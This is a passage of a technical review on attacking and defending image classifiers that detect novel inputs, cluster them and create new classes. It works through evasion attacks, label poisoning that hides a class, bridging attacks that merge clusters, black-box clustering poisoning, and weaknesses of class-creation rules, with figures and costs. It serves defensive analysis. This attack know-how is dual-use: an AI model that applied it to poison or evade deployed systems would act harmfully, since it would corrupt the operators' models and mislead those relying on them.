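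An attacker can hide a new class by altering its images so that the detector classifies them as known. The images then get an existing label, and the new class may never form. The attacker has to alter nearly every image of the class for as long as it is to stay hidden.

Early work concentrated on attacks that hide novel images from the detector. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) set two detectors to accept 95% of known CIFAR-10 images. The first, ODIN, caught more than 78% of unaltered images from each novel collection. With changes of up to 8 steps, it missed between 69% and 82% of images from four collections, and with 16 steps it missed at least 97%. The second detector, which relied on a special training procedure, never missed more than 47.5%. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this model only made it hard for their attack to find effective changes,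 in which case a better attack might have succeeded.

A year later, Song and colleagues attacked all six of their detectors. On three collections of photographs, the detectors missed between 82% and 100% of the altered novel images. The researchers then tried adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. For the Mahalanobis detector and novel images from ImageNet, this cut the miss rate under attack from 88.7% to 47.9% but raised the miss rate on unaltered images from 7.3% to 46.0%. A camera with that detector would miss nearly half the ordinary images of a new class, even if nobody ever attacked it.

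### What hardened detectors achieve

Newer defences have reduced that price without removing it. The detector of Stoica and colleagues, called ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each and scores them all. It takes the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ and a measure of how widely the scores vary, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$. The researchers expected scores to vary more for novel images, because the network has learned nothing reliable about them. The final score is

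$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

where $S_{95}$ is the level that 95% of held-back known images exceed and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for stability. Only images that already look familiar can earn the bonus. Without that condition, an image with a steady but very low score would gain from it too.

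Stoica and colleagues test both directions of attack, which is unusual. The results below are for CIFAR-10 and are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen novel one. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. PRO, the older defence, looks for the small change to an image that most lowers its confidence. Here both PRO and ROSS start from the same score, which estimates how close an image lies to the boundary between classes.

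| Detector | Known made to look novel, 4/255 | Novel made to look known, 4/255 | Known made to look novel, 8/255 | Novel made to look known, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| PRO | 72.4% | 47.6% | 54.1% | 19.6% |
| ROSS | 74.3% | 74.6% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

An AUROC of 3.8% means that an altered novel image almost always looks more familiar to the detector than a real known one. PRO helps much more against one direction of attack than the other, so a builder who tested only that direction would overestimate it. ROSS performs similarly against both, but at the stronger setting it does only slightly better than chance. These figures also don't show how many altered known images would reach the buffer, because AUROC isn't tied to a particular threshold.

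ROSS adds little processing time. The 25 copies raised it from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, since a graphics processor can handle them together. Its main drawback is that it misses many novel images. With little noise, a version of ROSS missed 32% of unaltered novel images, and its AUROC fell to 19% when the strongest attack made novel images look known. With the noise level that the researchers recommend, AUROC under that attack was 54%, but the detector missed 46% of unaltered novel images. For the sorting camera, this would mean missing 14 more of every 100 novel images. That is a lot for a class whose images already arrive slowly, though the researchers describe the sacrifice as minimal.

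Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report much better results from a new form of adversarial training. They also seek parameter values at which small changes barely affect the training loss. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector missed 18% of novel images without an attack and 78% under a standard one, while their detector missed 22% and 29%. Resistance to attack therefore need not ruin ordinary detection. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their detector missed about half of novel images with or without an attack, so a detector that resists attack can still be weak.

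Li and colleagues used standard attacks against a classifier's output, but an attacker who knows about the detector can target it too. *TriScore* (2026) measures how much more often such an attack succeeds. TriScore combines a confidence-based score with two other checks, and the researchers set it to raise false alarms on 5% of known images. They counted how often an altered image both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. When the attack ignored the detector, this happened for 16% to 77% of images, depending on the network. When the attack also targeted the detector, with the weight on that goal tuned by the researchers, the range was 86% to 99%. They conclude that TriScore is not robust to this attack. Putting too much weight on fooling the detector made the attack fail more often, so a builder who tries only one weight could mistake the failure of a badly tuned attack for a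 good defence.

A detector for industrial inspection, a task closer to the sorting camera's, was only partly robust to attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a hardened detector of faulty products had an AUROC of 97.7% on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of product photographs. An attack designed for every part of the defence reduced the AUROC to 67.1%. Stoica and colleagues found that an attack of this type was weaker than the standard one against ROSS, but they used only five noisy copies in that test. Their result is encouraging, but a builder should still commission an attack on the finished system.

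Most of these experiments change pixels directly. An attacker who puts objects in front of a camera can't do that, and usually can't see how the model works inside. Two older results suggest that these limits only partly protect a builder. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service that returned confidence scores, and needed about 3,000 queries on average to get a harmless image labelled as objectionable. Sending that many queries is easy to automate online, but slow and conspicuous with physical objects. They also printed altered signs, which a traffic-sign classifier confidently mistook for the signs they had chosen in 95.2% of attempts, under a range of physical conditions. An attacker can therefore work out a design elsewhere and bring the finished object to the camera. A builder can make this preparation harder by returning labels without scores and limiting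 how many queries one source can make.

An attacker may not need to calculate anything, because an unaltered object that resembles a known class often passes the novelty detector. Someone who can choose what to submit could pick such objects.

### A class hidden before release

The attacks above start after release. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe one that takes place earlier, while people are labelling the training data. The attacker adds images of a class that isn't on the list and labels them as a known class, the target. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of added images and $t$ the target, then the model learns from

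$$\mathcal{D}\ \cup\ \{(x,t):x\in\mathcal{P}\}$$

The model learns to classify the hidden class as part of the target class. If someone had labelled images of batteries as cans, the camera would later classify batteries as cans. The attacker doesn't need to alter any image, before or after release.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For every ordered pair of classes, they relabelled all training images of one class (the hidden class) as the other (the target), which gave 90 poisoned models per collection. The models assigned 93.4% of new images of the hidden class to the target on CIFAR-10, and 77.2% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy on the other classes was 93.0%, against 93.5% for clean models, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

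These models were not tested with a novelty detector, so the effect on the loop is a strong inference. The model has learned to label the hidden class confidently, and the target class's prototype and spread already include hidden-class images. A detector that uses either confidence or distance would probably treat most of those images as known, so they would never reach the buffer. If the held-back images contain the same labelling errors, the threshold set on them will allow for those errors too.

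The attacker needs considerable access to the training labels. Relabelling a whole class in CIFAR-10 means changing the labels of 5,000 images, as many as the target class already has, and the experiments don't establish how few would be enough. A labelling contractor or dataset publisher might be able to do this, but someone who can only put objects in front of a camera can't. The same mislabelling can also happen by accident if labellers who don't recognise a rare object file it under the nearest class they know.

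Yang and colleagues also propose a way to find such a class without the training data. The defender needs the model and a few clean images of each known class, 30 in their tests. The method first works out which features the model relies on for each known class $k$ and averages them into a vector $\mu_k$. It then searches for an artificial image $z$ that the model labels confidently even though its features resemble none of the known classes, by minimising

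$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\cos(S_a(z),\mu_k)\big)+\beta H(z)$$

Here $K$ is the number of known classes and $S_a(z)$ is the feature vector of $z$. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. $H(z)$ is the model's uncertainty about the label, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. An image that the model labels confidently but that resembles no known class should be hard to find in a clean model, whereas a poisoned model's hidden class provides one. The method runs the search from 64 random starting points, keeps the results that the model labels confidently, and picks the one least like any known class. If its resemblance to the known classes is below a threshold, the method reports an attack with that image's label as the target.

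The researchers report a measure like AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one. Their method scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny ImageNet, and a detection counted only if the method also named the right target. Two existing backdoor detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.60, presumably because they look for a trigger and this attack has none. Each collection had only ten clean models, so the false alarm rate is uncertain. A method that scores 0.77 is too unreliable to clear a model for release, but a detection could justify examining the model more closely.

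The search also produces pictures. On CIFAR-10, it often produced cross shapes like a body and wings for models with hidden aeroplanes, and triangles like sails for models with hidden ships. Someone who knows what might appear in front of the camera could recognise such a shape. A builder who still has the training data can also cluster the images within each known class and inspect the groups, but Yang and colleagues point out that a separate group isn't proof of a separate class.

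### Blur, new light and new angles

Accidental damage to an image can also move its score across the threshold in either direction. Song and colleagues applied 22 kinds of damage to novel images, including blur, noise, weather effects and changes in light and geometry. With the Mahalanobis detector, blur and geometric changes made the miss rate about five times as high on two collections of photographs, but slightly lowered it on two other collections. A dirty lens could therefore make the camera miss a new class, and a builder can't predict whether it will without testing.

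Song and colleagues damaged only novel images, so their results don't show what happens to known classes in new conditions. A bottle under a new lamp is still a bottle, but the detector can flag it as novel because it only measures how much an image resembles the ones it was built on. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, a lamp that lowered every known image's score by one standard deviation would raise the share of known images flagged from 5% to 26%. With a 99% threshold, the share would rise from 1% to 9%, which is fewer images but a larger relative increase.

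New angles are a particular risk because the images they affect tend to look alike. If every training picture of a carton shows it standing up, cartons lying flat may score as novel, and they could easily form a cluster and become a class of their own. This is an inference, but the problem could arise without an attacker or an equipment fault if workers at a site load the line differently.

Stoica and colleagues say that their threshold needs resetting only when the known data change substantially. A new site with different lamps could be such a change, and the builder should then reset the threshold using labelled images from that site. Letting the system reset the threshold by itself so that 95% of recent images pass would be risky, because a sudden influx of novel objects would loosen the threshold and let many of them through. An attacker who noticed the rule could loosen the threshold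 deliberately by submitting strange objects for a few days before the ones they wanted to get through.

A builder can check for these problems before release by leaving one site out of both training and threshold setting, then running that site's images of known classes through the detector. If 95% of images pass at the other sites but only 74% pass at this one, each new installation could send about a quarter of its ordinary images to the buffer from the first day.

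## Clustering the buffered inputs

The clustering algorithm groups the buffered images, so one mistake can give many of them a wrong pseudo-label. The experiments below attacked or degraded clustering alone, without a detector before it or a class-creation rule after it, so any conclusion about the whole loop is an inference.

### Three algorithms and six points

Real feature vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but one number per image is enough to show how the algorithms differ. Suppose the buffer holds six images with features 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10.

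Single-linkage clustering starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between clusters $A$ and $B$ is the distance between their closest members:

$$d(A,B)=\min_{a\in A,\;b\in B}\|a-b\|$$

The builder sets a cutoff, the widest gap across which the algorithm may join inputs. With a cutoff of 2, the algorithm separates {0, 1, 2} from {8, 9, 10} because the gap between them is 6.

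K-means needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between images and centres,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\|x-\mu_j\|^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$. With $k=2$ it finds the same two clusters, centred at 1 and 9. With $k=3$ it has to split one of them.

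The loop of Jafarzadeh and colleagues uses FINCH, an algorithm that doesn't need a cutoff or a preset number of clusters. FINCH links each image to its nearest neighbour and treats images that are linked, directly or through others, as one cluster. It then replaces each cluster with its average and repeats the process. Each round gives a coarser grouping, and the builder still has to choose which round to use. On the six points, the first round finds the same two clusters and the second merges them.

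Each algorithm therefore has a setting whose right value depends on classes nobody has seen yet. He and colleagues describe one method that estimates the number of classes by running k-means with different numbers of clusters and keeping the number that gives the best accuracy on the labelled data. This should work if the novel classes are about as varied as the known ones. If the sorting camera's known classes are broad, such as bottle and can, but the novel ones are individual brands, the estimate will probably be too low. Other methods split and merge clusters during training, so they don't need a fixed number of clusters, but they do need a rule for when to split.

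### How two planted points join two clusters

Bridging means placing inputs in the gap between two clusters so that the algorithm merges them. If an attacker adds points at 4 and 6 to the example, no gap is wider than 2, and single linkage puts all eight points into one cluster. To bridge a gap $g$ when the cutoff is $t$, the attacker needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{g}{t}\right\rceil-1$$

points, which is two here. The size of the clusters doesn't matter, so the same two points would join clusters of 3,000 images. A cutoff of 1 would raise the price to five points, but it would also break up any real class whose images lie more than 1 apart.

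K-means keeps the two clusters separate after the same attack, although their centres move from 1 and 9 to 1.75 and 8.25. But a different attack, a single planted point at 40, makes k-means with $k=2$ put all six original points into one cluster and the planted point into the other, because that grouping has a total squared distance of 100, compared with about 725 if the original clusters stay apart. Single linkage would leave the point at 40 on its own and keep the original clusters unchanged.

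FINCH also keeps the original clusters apart in its first round when the attacker adds points at 4 and 6, because it uses only one nearest neighbour for each point. This is weak evidence of safety, since an attacker who knew that the system used FINCH would choose other positions.

### Attacks that know everything

Biggio and colleagues tested bridging on malicious software and handwritten digits. Their attacker knew the whole system, which used single linkage, and planted each new sample midway between two neighbouring clusters. They also gave the defence an unrealistic advantage by letting the algorithm use, after each planted sample, whichever number of clusters best matched the result without an attack.

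The software test used sets of 475 samples, each described by six features of its web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The algorithm produced about nine clusters at the start, and between 20 and 25 after the attacker had planted 25 samples, or 5% of the data. Bridging caused more splitting than merging, probably because the algorithm could undo a bridge only with a stricter cutoff, which also broke up real groups. Random points had no effect, since each became a cluster of its own.

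Clustering was more fragile on the digit data, 990 images of 0, 1 and 6 that initially formed three clusters. When the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, or about two images, the number of clusters rose to 100, the maximum allowed. Nearly all of these clusters contained images of only one digit, so a check for mixed clusters would have found little wrong. But the average cluster held about ten images, half the camera's minimum of 20, so a similar attack on the loop could stop real classes from forming.

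Random images again had no effect. Each digit image has 784 pixels, and in a space with that many dimensions a random image lies far from every cluster. But Biggio and colleagues warn that having so many dimensions makes clustering much more vulnerable to carefully designed images.

The researchers also tried to hide one group inside another by altering 100 images of the digit 3 to look more like the nearest images of a 6. With moderate changes, all the 3s joined the cluster of 6s, although they still looked like 3s. With larger changes, the algorithm separated some of them again, because fewer altered images remained between the two groups to connect them. Testing only one size of change could therefore miss the most damaging one. In a deployed model that adds its own classes, this attack could merge two new classes before either had a label.

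### The attack on Malheur

*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack on Malheur, a working open-source security tool that groups malicious software by behaviour. Malheur runs each sample in an isolated environment, records the system calls it makes, and converts them into a vector. After clustering, Malheur can assign new samples to the groups it has found, much as the loop assigns images to discovered classes.

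The attacker could only add behaviour to real malicious programs, so that the planted samples still worked. The test used 3,131 samples collected up to 2009, half of them to set the cutoff. Planting 2% reduced the clusters from 40 to 5, and planting 5% merged everything into one. The researchers conclude that 3% may be enough to subvert the clustering completely. Random additions again failed.

The attack was less effective on a second collection, of 657 samples from 2013. It stopped working before it had merged all the clusters, because the planted samples landed too far from the groups they were meant to join. Biggio and colleagues suspect that the attacker had too few features to manipulate. That explanation is uncertain, since the two collections had similar numbers of features (78 and 85).

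The 3% figure is for a worst case, in which the attacker knew all the data and the exact cutoff. The researchers say an attacker who had to estimate the cutoff would need more samples. They also switched off Malheur's option to cluster a small set of representative samples instead of all the data. With that option on, they would have had to redesign the attack substantially.

For the sorting camera, 3% of a 1,000-image buffer is 30 images, and an attacker would have to submit about 43 to get that many past the detector. That is close to the 29 submissions needed to plant a false class, so an attacker who could submit enough images for that attack could also submit enough for this one. Making the images is the hard part, because the attacker needs an object whose features fall between two clusters, in a buffer whose contents they can't see. A programmer, by contrast, can add a system call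 to a program at will.

### Attacks that don't know the algorithm

An attacker may not need to know which clustering algorithm a system uses. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, assume that the attacker can submit data and see the clusters that come back. The attack starts with a random pattern of changes $\varepsilon$ to the data $X$. It then repeatedly combines and alters earlier patterns, looking for the lowest value of

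$$\phi\big(C(X),\,C(X+\varepsilon)\big)+\lambda\,\|\varepsilon\|_0\,\|\varepsilon\|_\infty$$

Here $C$ is the clustering algorithm and $\phi$ measures how similar the clusters are before and after the changes. The last term penalises the number of altered values times the size of the largest alteration, so the search favours changes that are hard to notice.

The main tests used 110 queries, which damaged k-means, spectral clustering and a hierarchical algorithm that merges clusters by how much their spread would grow. They also damaged two ensembles, one of which ran k-means 20 times and kept the best result. Biggio and colleagues had suggested, but not tested, that algorithms based on averages might resist poisoning better than single linkage. K-means was far from immune in these experiments, though it held up better than spectral clustering.

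Besides having query access, the attacker in Cinà and colleagues' tests could see the feature data and alter samples already in the dataset, up to 60% of one class in the clothing test. These results are therefore poor evidence that a few planted images would be enough. In a separate test, the attacker altered only one handwritten digit, and the hierarchical algorithm put about 9 to 24 digits in the wrong cluster, depending on the data and the size of the change. K-means misplaced two samples in a collection of wheat-seed measurements and five in one of hand postures.

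An outsider would struggle to run the search on the camera itself. The camera clusters about every five hours, so 110 rounds would take about three weeks, and the buffer would hold different images each time. The attacker could instead collect similar images and experiment on a copy of the system. Cinà and colleagues tested something close to this. They developed an attack on one sample of 1,600 clothing images and tried it on another sample from the same source, where it still worsened the clustering.

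### What defences cost

The most obvious defence is to change the clustering algorithm. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members, so a thin chain of planted points no longer brings the clusters close together. However, it tends to split classes with varied images, such as cartons photographed from many angles. Changing the algorithm is also only a partial defence, since Cinà and colleagues cite attacks on complete linkage and on DBSCAN, an algorithm that requires a minimum density of points.

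A builder can also limit the features an attacker can manipulate. Biggio and colleagues suggest this as a research direction after the attack stalled on the 2013 samples. But using fewer features makes similar classes harder to tell apart, and with an image encoder it is rarely obvious which features to remove.

Another option is to cluster several random halves of the buffer and keep only the groups that recur. In the six-point example, at most a quarter of random halves contain both planted points, so the bridge is usually missing. If the attacker plants three near-copies at each position, 77% of the halves, or $(1-1/8)^2$, contain at least one copy from each position. The defence raises the number of images the attacker needs from two to about six, which helps but may not be enough. It also slows discovery. A real class with 24 buffered images has only about 12 in each half, so the builder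 must either lower the 20-image minimum for these trial runs or wait for more images.

He and colleagues describe a method that compares the clusters from FINCH with those from k-means. Because a bridge and a distant outlier affect these algorithms differently, disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is less informative if both algorithms use the same encoder, because they can make the same mistake, as NELL's components did.

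### Rare classes and repeated images

Even without an attacker, clustering can fail because the buffer misrepresents what the camera sees. Research on generalized category discovery is relevant because it sorts unlabelled data that mixes known and novel classes, as the camera's buffer does. He et al. point out that current methods often assume balanced classes and images from one domain, conditions that seldom hold in practice.

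The camera's buffer is very unbalanced, with roughly 14 novel images in every 1,000. Suppose the other 986 form one large bell-shaped group and a builder runs k-means with two clusters. Unless the novel images lie about eight standard deviations from the large group's centre, k-means will cut that group in half instead of separating them, because halving it reduces the total squared distance more. A purer buffer makes clustering easier. With the stricter 99% detector threshold, the buffer would hold about 42 novel images, and the distance needed would fall to about five standard deviations.

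Methods that also train the encoder can introduce another imbalance. In *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied SimGCD, a widely used method for generalized category discovery. They measured how much of the novel classes' features lay along directions that mainly describe known classes. This share rose sharply early in training and stayed high, which made novel classes harder to separate. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise to the labelled data, whose training signal is stronger and more consistent than the unlabelled data's. A frozen encoder avoids this problem.

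Near-duplicates cause the opposite error, a cluster that is too easy to find. If one bottle gets stuck in front of the camera and produces 20 almost identical images, any of the three algorithms is likely to group them into an unusually tight cluster, even though they are evidence about only one object. In k-means, copies also shift the centre towards them. Adding 20 more copies of the point at 2 would move the centre of {0, 1, 2} from 1 to about 1.9.

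A builder can remove near-copies before clustering, or count images taken within a few seconds of each other as one. But mass-produced objects look alike, so a strict filter may delete most of a genuine new class. Removing duplicates also does little against bridging, because the planted points need to be spaced out. In the Malheur attack, the researchers discarded duplicate planted samples themselves because duplicates could weaken the attack.

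### Damaged images and new conditions

Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, measured how much damaged images harm category discovery across five image collections. In each run, Wang applied one kind of damage, such as noise, fog or blur, to a random 25% of the unlabelled images, always at the strongest of five levels. The labelled images stayed clean.

SimGCD lost between 14.5 and 37.6 percentage points of accuracy. The damage also affected clean images. If only the damaged quarter of the images had been misclassified, accuracy on novel classes could have fallen by at most a quarter. The drop exceeded that limit on all five collections, by 22.8 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.7 points on the aircraft collection.

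A likely reason is that the encoder groups images by damage as well as by content. Before any training on CIFAR-100 with added noise, every damaged image of a novel class had another damaged image as its nearest neighbour. FINCH starts by linking nearest neighbours, so it would probably group damaged images with each other first. This is an inference, since Wang didn't test FINCH.

The table gives accuracy on all unlabelled images when a quarter of them were damaged. HiLo is a method for domain shift, where some images come from a different setting, such as drawings instead of photographs. It is designed to separate information about the setting from information about the object. Robust-GCD is Wang's method, and the last column shows how much of the accuracy SimGCD lost was recovered by Robust-GCD.

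| Collection | SimGCD | HiLo | Robust-GCD | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 92.3% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.8% | 54.1% | 71.6% | 65% |
| Birds | 41.6% | 41.7% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Cars | 33.4% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 96% |
| Aircraft | 40.1% | 37.1% | 46.4% | 43% |

HiLo helped considerably on CIFAR-10, made little difference on three other datasets and did worse than SimGCD on aircraft. A method designed for a new site with different lamps may not also cope with a scratched lens.

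Robust-GCD estimates what kind of damage the unlabelled images have, applies the same damage to copies of the labelled images, and trains on both. Later in training, it also adds damaged copies of the novel images that the model is most confident about, using the model's own labels. On CIFAR-100 with noise, adding only the labelled copies raised accuracy on damaged images of known classes from 2.6% to 61.0%. But it reduced accuracy on damaged novel images from 8.2% to zero, which Wang suspects happened because the model assigned them to known classes. Adding the copies with the model's own labels raised accuracy on damaged novel images to 36.8%. So training a system to tolerate dirty lenses with damaged images of known classes only may make it worse at finding new classes.

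Estimating the kind of damage improved overall accuracy only slightly compared with choosing it at random. When Wang gave each copy a random kind of strong damage, overall accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 69.7% for the estimated kind and 50.7% for SimGCD. The gap was larger with fog, where accuracy was 65.0% with random damage and 68.3% with estimated damage. Random damage is much simpler to implement and may be good enough for many systems.

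Robust-GCD lowered accuracy on clean images of novel aircraft from 47.6% to 42.6%. It also depends on a good imitation of the damage. Its library didn't include the blur of textured glass, and when CIFAR-100 images were blurred that way, it correctly classified only 4.6% of the images from known classes, even after fitting a new imitation.

These figures are provisional. Wang's paper is a single-author preprint, every result comes from one run, and the methods were given the number of classes in advance. A survey by He and colleagues supports the premise that real data seldom come from one uniform source, but it doesn't confirm the size of these losses. Random damage also differs from a real fault, which usually affects every image from one camera. A builder can run a more relevant test by damaging all the images from one site and checking whether they form their own clusters.

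### Telling an attack from a fault

An operator who sees strange clusters has to decide whether to look for an attacker or a fault such as a broken lamp. The experiments suggest some differences between the two cases, but none of the studies tested whether operators could use them.

| | Planted images | Faulty or skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.2% to 5% in the single-linkage attacks | Can be large; 25% in Wang's main tests |
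| Number of clusters | Fell from 40 to 5 with Malheur, rose from 3 to 100 with digits | May rise if classes split into clean and damaged groups |
| Appearance | May look normal or like a mix of two classes | Often share a visible fault or are near-copies |
| Source and timing | Chosen by the attacker | Often one camera, from one moment on |

The number of clusters alone is a poor alarm because attacks both raised and lowered it. The operator can learn more by removing a few images and clustering again. In the six-point example, deleting either planted point separates the clusters, whereas a group of 200 blurred images will stay together after any two are removed. With single linkage, software can look for links whose removal would split a large cluster and show the operator the images at each end. An image of a crushed bottle may fall between the bottles and the cans without any attack, so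 such a link is a reason to check where the image came from but does not prove an attack. An attacker who plants several bridges can defeat a test that removes only one image at a time.

Image quality is easier to check automatically. Wang's method computes the variance $v$ of an image's fine detail, which blur usually lowers and noise usually raises, and compares it with clean labelled images:

$$z=\frac{\log v-m}{s}$$

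Here $m$ is the median of $\log v$ on the clean images, and $s$ is the median distance of those values from $m$. An image with $|z|$ above 3 is probably damaged. This measure misses changes in brightness and colour, for which Wang uses other statistics. A novel object with an unusual texture, such as wire mesh, could also score above 3, so deleting every flagged image would remove some of the classes the system is supposed to find.

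The same comparison can estimate how much of the buffer is damaged. About half of undamaged images should look more ordinary than the median labelled image. If only 400 of 1,000 buffered images do, instead of the expected 500, the estimate is $1-400/500$, or 20%. Novel objects can inflate this estimate, so a sudden change is more informative than the level.

An attacker can imitate a camera fault by submitting scuffed or dirty objects. But a dirty lens also blurs the same camera's images of known objects. If those images are still sharp, the operator should suspect the submitted objects.

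## Deciding when a cluster becomes a class

Clustering returns groups even when the buffer holds nothing new, so the system uses a class-creation rule to choose which groups become classes. This rule is the last automatic check before a cluster produces pseudo-labels. The studies below tested such rules on ordinary data with no attacker, so any account of how an attacker would get past them is an inference.

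### Size and spread

Jafarzadeh and colleagues require a cluster to have at least 20 images, without too much scatter among them, before it becomes a class. They set a minimum size because some classifiers can't fit a class to fewer than about five images, and because small clusters are often fragments of a larger class. Avoiding fragments required the larger minimum, so they used 20.

The scatter test stands in for something the system can't measure. If a share $p_c$ of a cluster's images has the human label $c$, the cluster's entropy is

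$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

which is zero when every image has the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. A deployed system has no labels for its buffered images. On labelled validation images, however, Jafarzadeh and colleagues noticed that mixed clusters also tend to be more scattered. They measured scatter by straight-line distance and by angle, then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the purest clusters from the rest using those two numbers. It starts checking only when there are four clusters, so a round that produced three would apparently skip the test.

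Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested whether these checks help by comparing systems that had them with simpler systems that didn't. The table gives each group's best score on the combined measure described earlier.

| Unseen classes | Images of each unseen class | Best score without checks | Best score with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.552 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.481 | 0.557 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.471 | 0.467 |
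| 50 | 50 | 0.486 | 0.442 |

The paper claims that the system with checks won with 5, 10 and 25 unseen classes, but its own figures show a narrow loss at 25, smaller than the variation between runs. With 50, the best system without checks was clearly better.

The minimum size probably explains the reversal, because a minimum that works for a few common classes can shut out many rare ones. Jafarzadeh and colleagues don't discuss this explanation. Their scores cover the last 1,000 images of a 5,000-image test. By the time scoring starts, about 400 images of each unseen class have arrived in the 5-class test, but only about 40 in the 50-class test. In the 50-class test, half of a class's images therefore have to get past the detector and into one cluster before the system can add the class.

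The scatter test itself was useful when it learned from the five purest validation clusters as examples of good ones. With the best pair of encoders, this version raised the score by between 0.02 and 0.07 in all four tests. A stricter version, which learned from only the purest cluster, lowered the score for all seven encoder combinations tested with 50 unseen classes. Its criterion for a good cluster was presumably so narrow that it rejected real classes. Tightening this test for safety may therefore produce a system that discovers very little.

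### Planted images are tight

The scatter test is a better safeguard against some attacks than others. Take the variance of a cluster, the average squared distance of its images from their mean:

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z_i-\mu\|^2$$

In the six-point example from the discussion of clustering, the real cluster {0, 1, 2} has a variance of 0.67. If an attacker adds two points that bridge the gap to {8, 9, 10}, the merged cluster has a variance of 12.75, and a scatter test should reject it. Rejecting it prevents a mixed class, but the images go back to the buffer with the bridge still in place, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the two real classes from forming has succeeded.

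If the attacker plants a cluster at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, its variance is 0.007, a hundredth of the real cluster's. The camera's encoder would produce a similarly tight cluster from twenty photographs of one object, turned slightly between shots. A test that rejects scattered clusters would pass such a cluster more easily than a real class, which varies more. A bottle stuck in front of the camera would pass for the same reason. This is an inference from the formula, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues did not test it.

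A builder could add a lower limit and reject any cluster tighter than the tightest known class. This check takes very little compute and should keep the stuck bottle from becoming a class. An attacker can get round it by varying the lighting and the angle, or by using several similar objects. The limit can also reject genuine classes of mass-produced goods photographed in a fixed position, because they are almost identical.

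Scatter also doesn't measure where a cluster lies. Twenty crushed bottles may form a tight group beside the bottle class, and a test based only on scatter would accept them as a separate class.

### Comparing a cluster with existing classes

Researchers studied this problem in data streams, such as network traffic or card payments, for years before it reached image classifiers. *Novelty detection with application to data streams* (Gama, de Carvalho and Spinosa, 2009) presents OLINDDA, which clusters the inputs its current model can't explain and tests each cluster for cohesiveness and representativeness. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), OLINDDA then either merges the cluster with a similar existing one or adds it as new. Merging would avoid the second bottle class, but it would also change what counts as a bottle, so a planted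 cluster close to a known class could stretch that class.

ECSMiner puts tightness and separation into one number. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, train several classifiers on successive chunks of a stream. An input goes into the buffer only if it lies outside the region that any of them has learned. For a buffered input $x$, let $a(x)$ be its average distance to its $q$ nearest neighbours in the buffer. Let $b(x)$ be its average distance to the $q$ nearest members of the closest existing class. The score is

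$$\frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max(a(x),\,b(x))}$$

ECSMiner scores each buffered input by comparing $a$, its mean distance to its $q$ nearest neighbours in the buffer, with $b$, its mean distance to its $q$ nearest neighbours in the closest existing class. The score, $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the input is closer to other buffered inputs than to any existing class. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 8, the score is 0.75. ECSMiner declares a new class only when more than $q$ buffered inputs have positive scores and every classifier agrees.

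For the crushed bottles, $b$ would be small, so their scores would be low and perhaps negative. A real new class that resembles a known one would score low for the same reason. The planted photographs of a single object also benefit from this rule, because their $a$ is close to zero, which pushes the score towards 1. Masud and colleagues say that groups from real new classes score at least 0.9 in almost all their datasets, so the planted group could look slightly more convincing than a real one. This is also an inference, since they tested no attacks.

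Masud and colleagues acknowledge that a larger $q$ gives more confidence that a class is real but makes the system miss any class with $q$ or fewer members in a chunk. ECSMiner also drops buffered inputs once they are older than one chunk, which makes it even harder to collect enough examples of a rare class.

ECSMiner assumes that true labels arrive after a delay, so it can correct mistakes that a label-free system can't. If two new classes appear together, it marks the members of both as "novel" and learns to tell them apart when the labels arrive. Without those labels, the two classes would stay merged.

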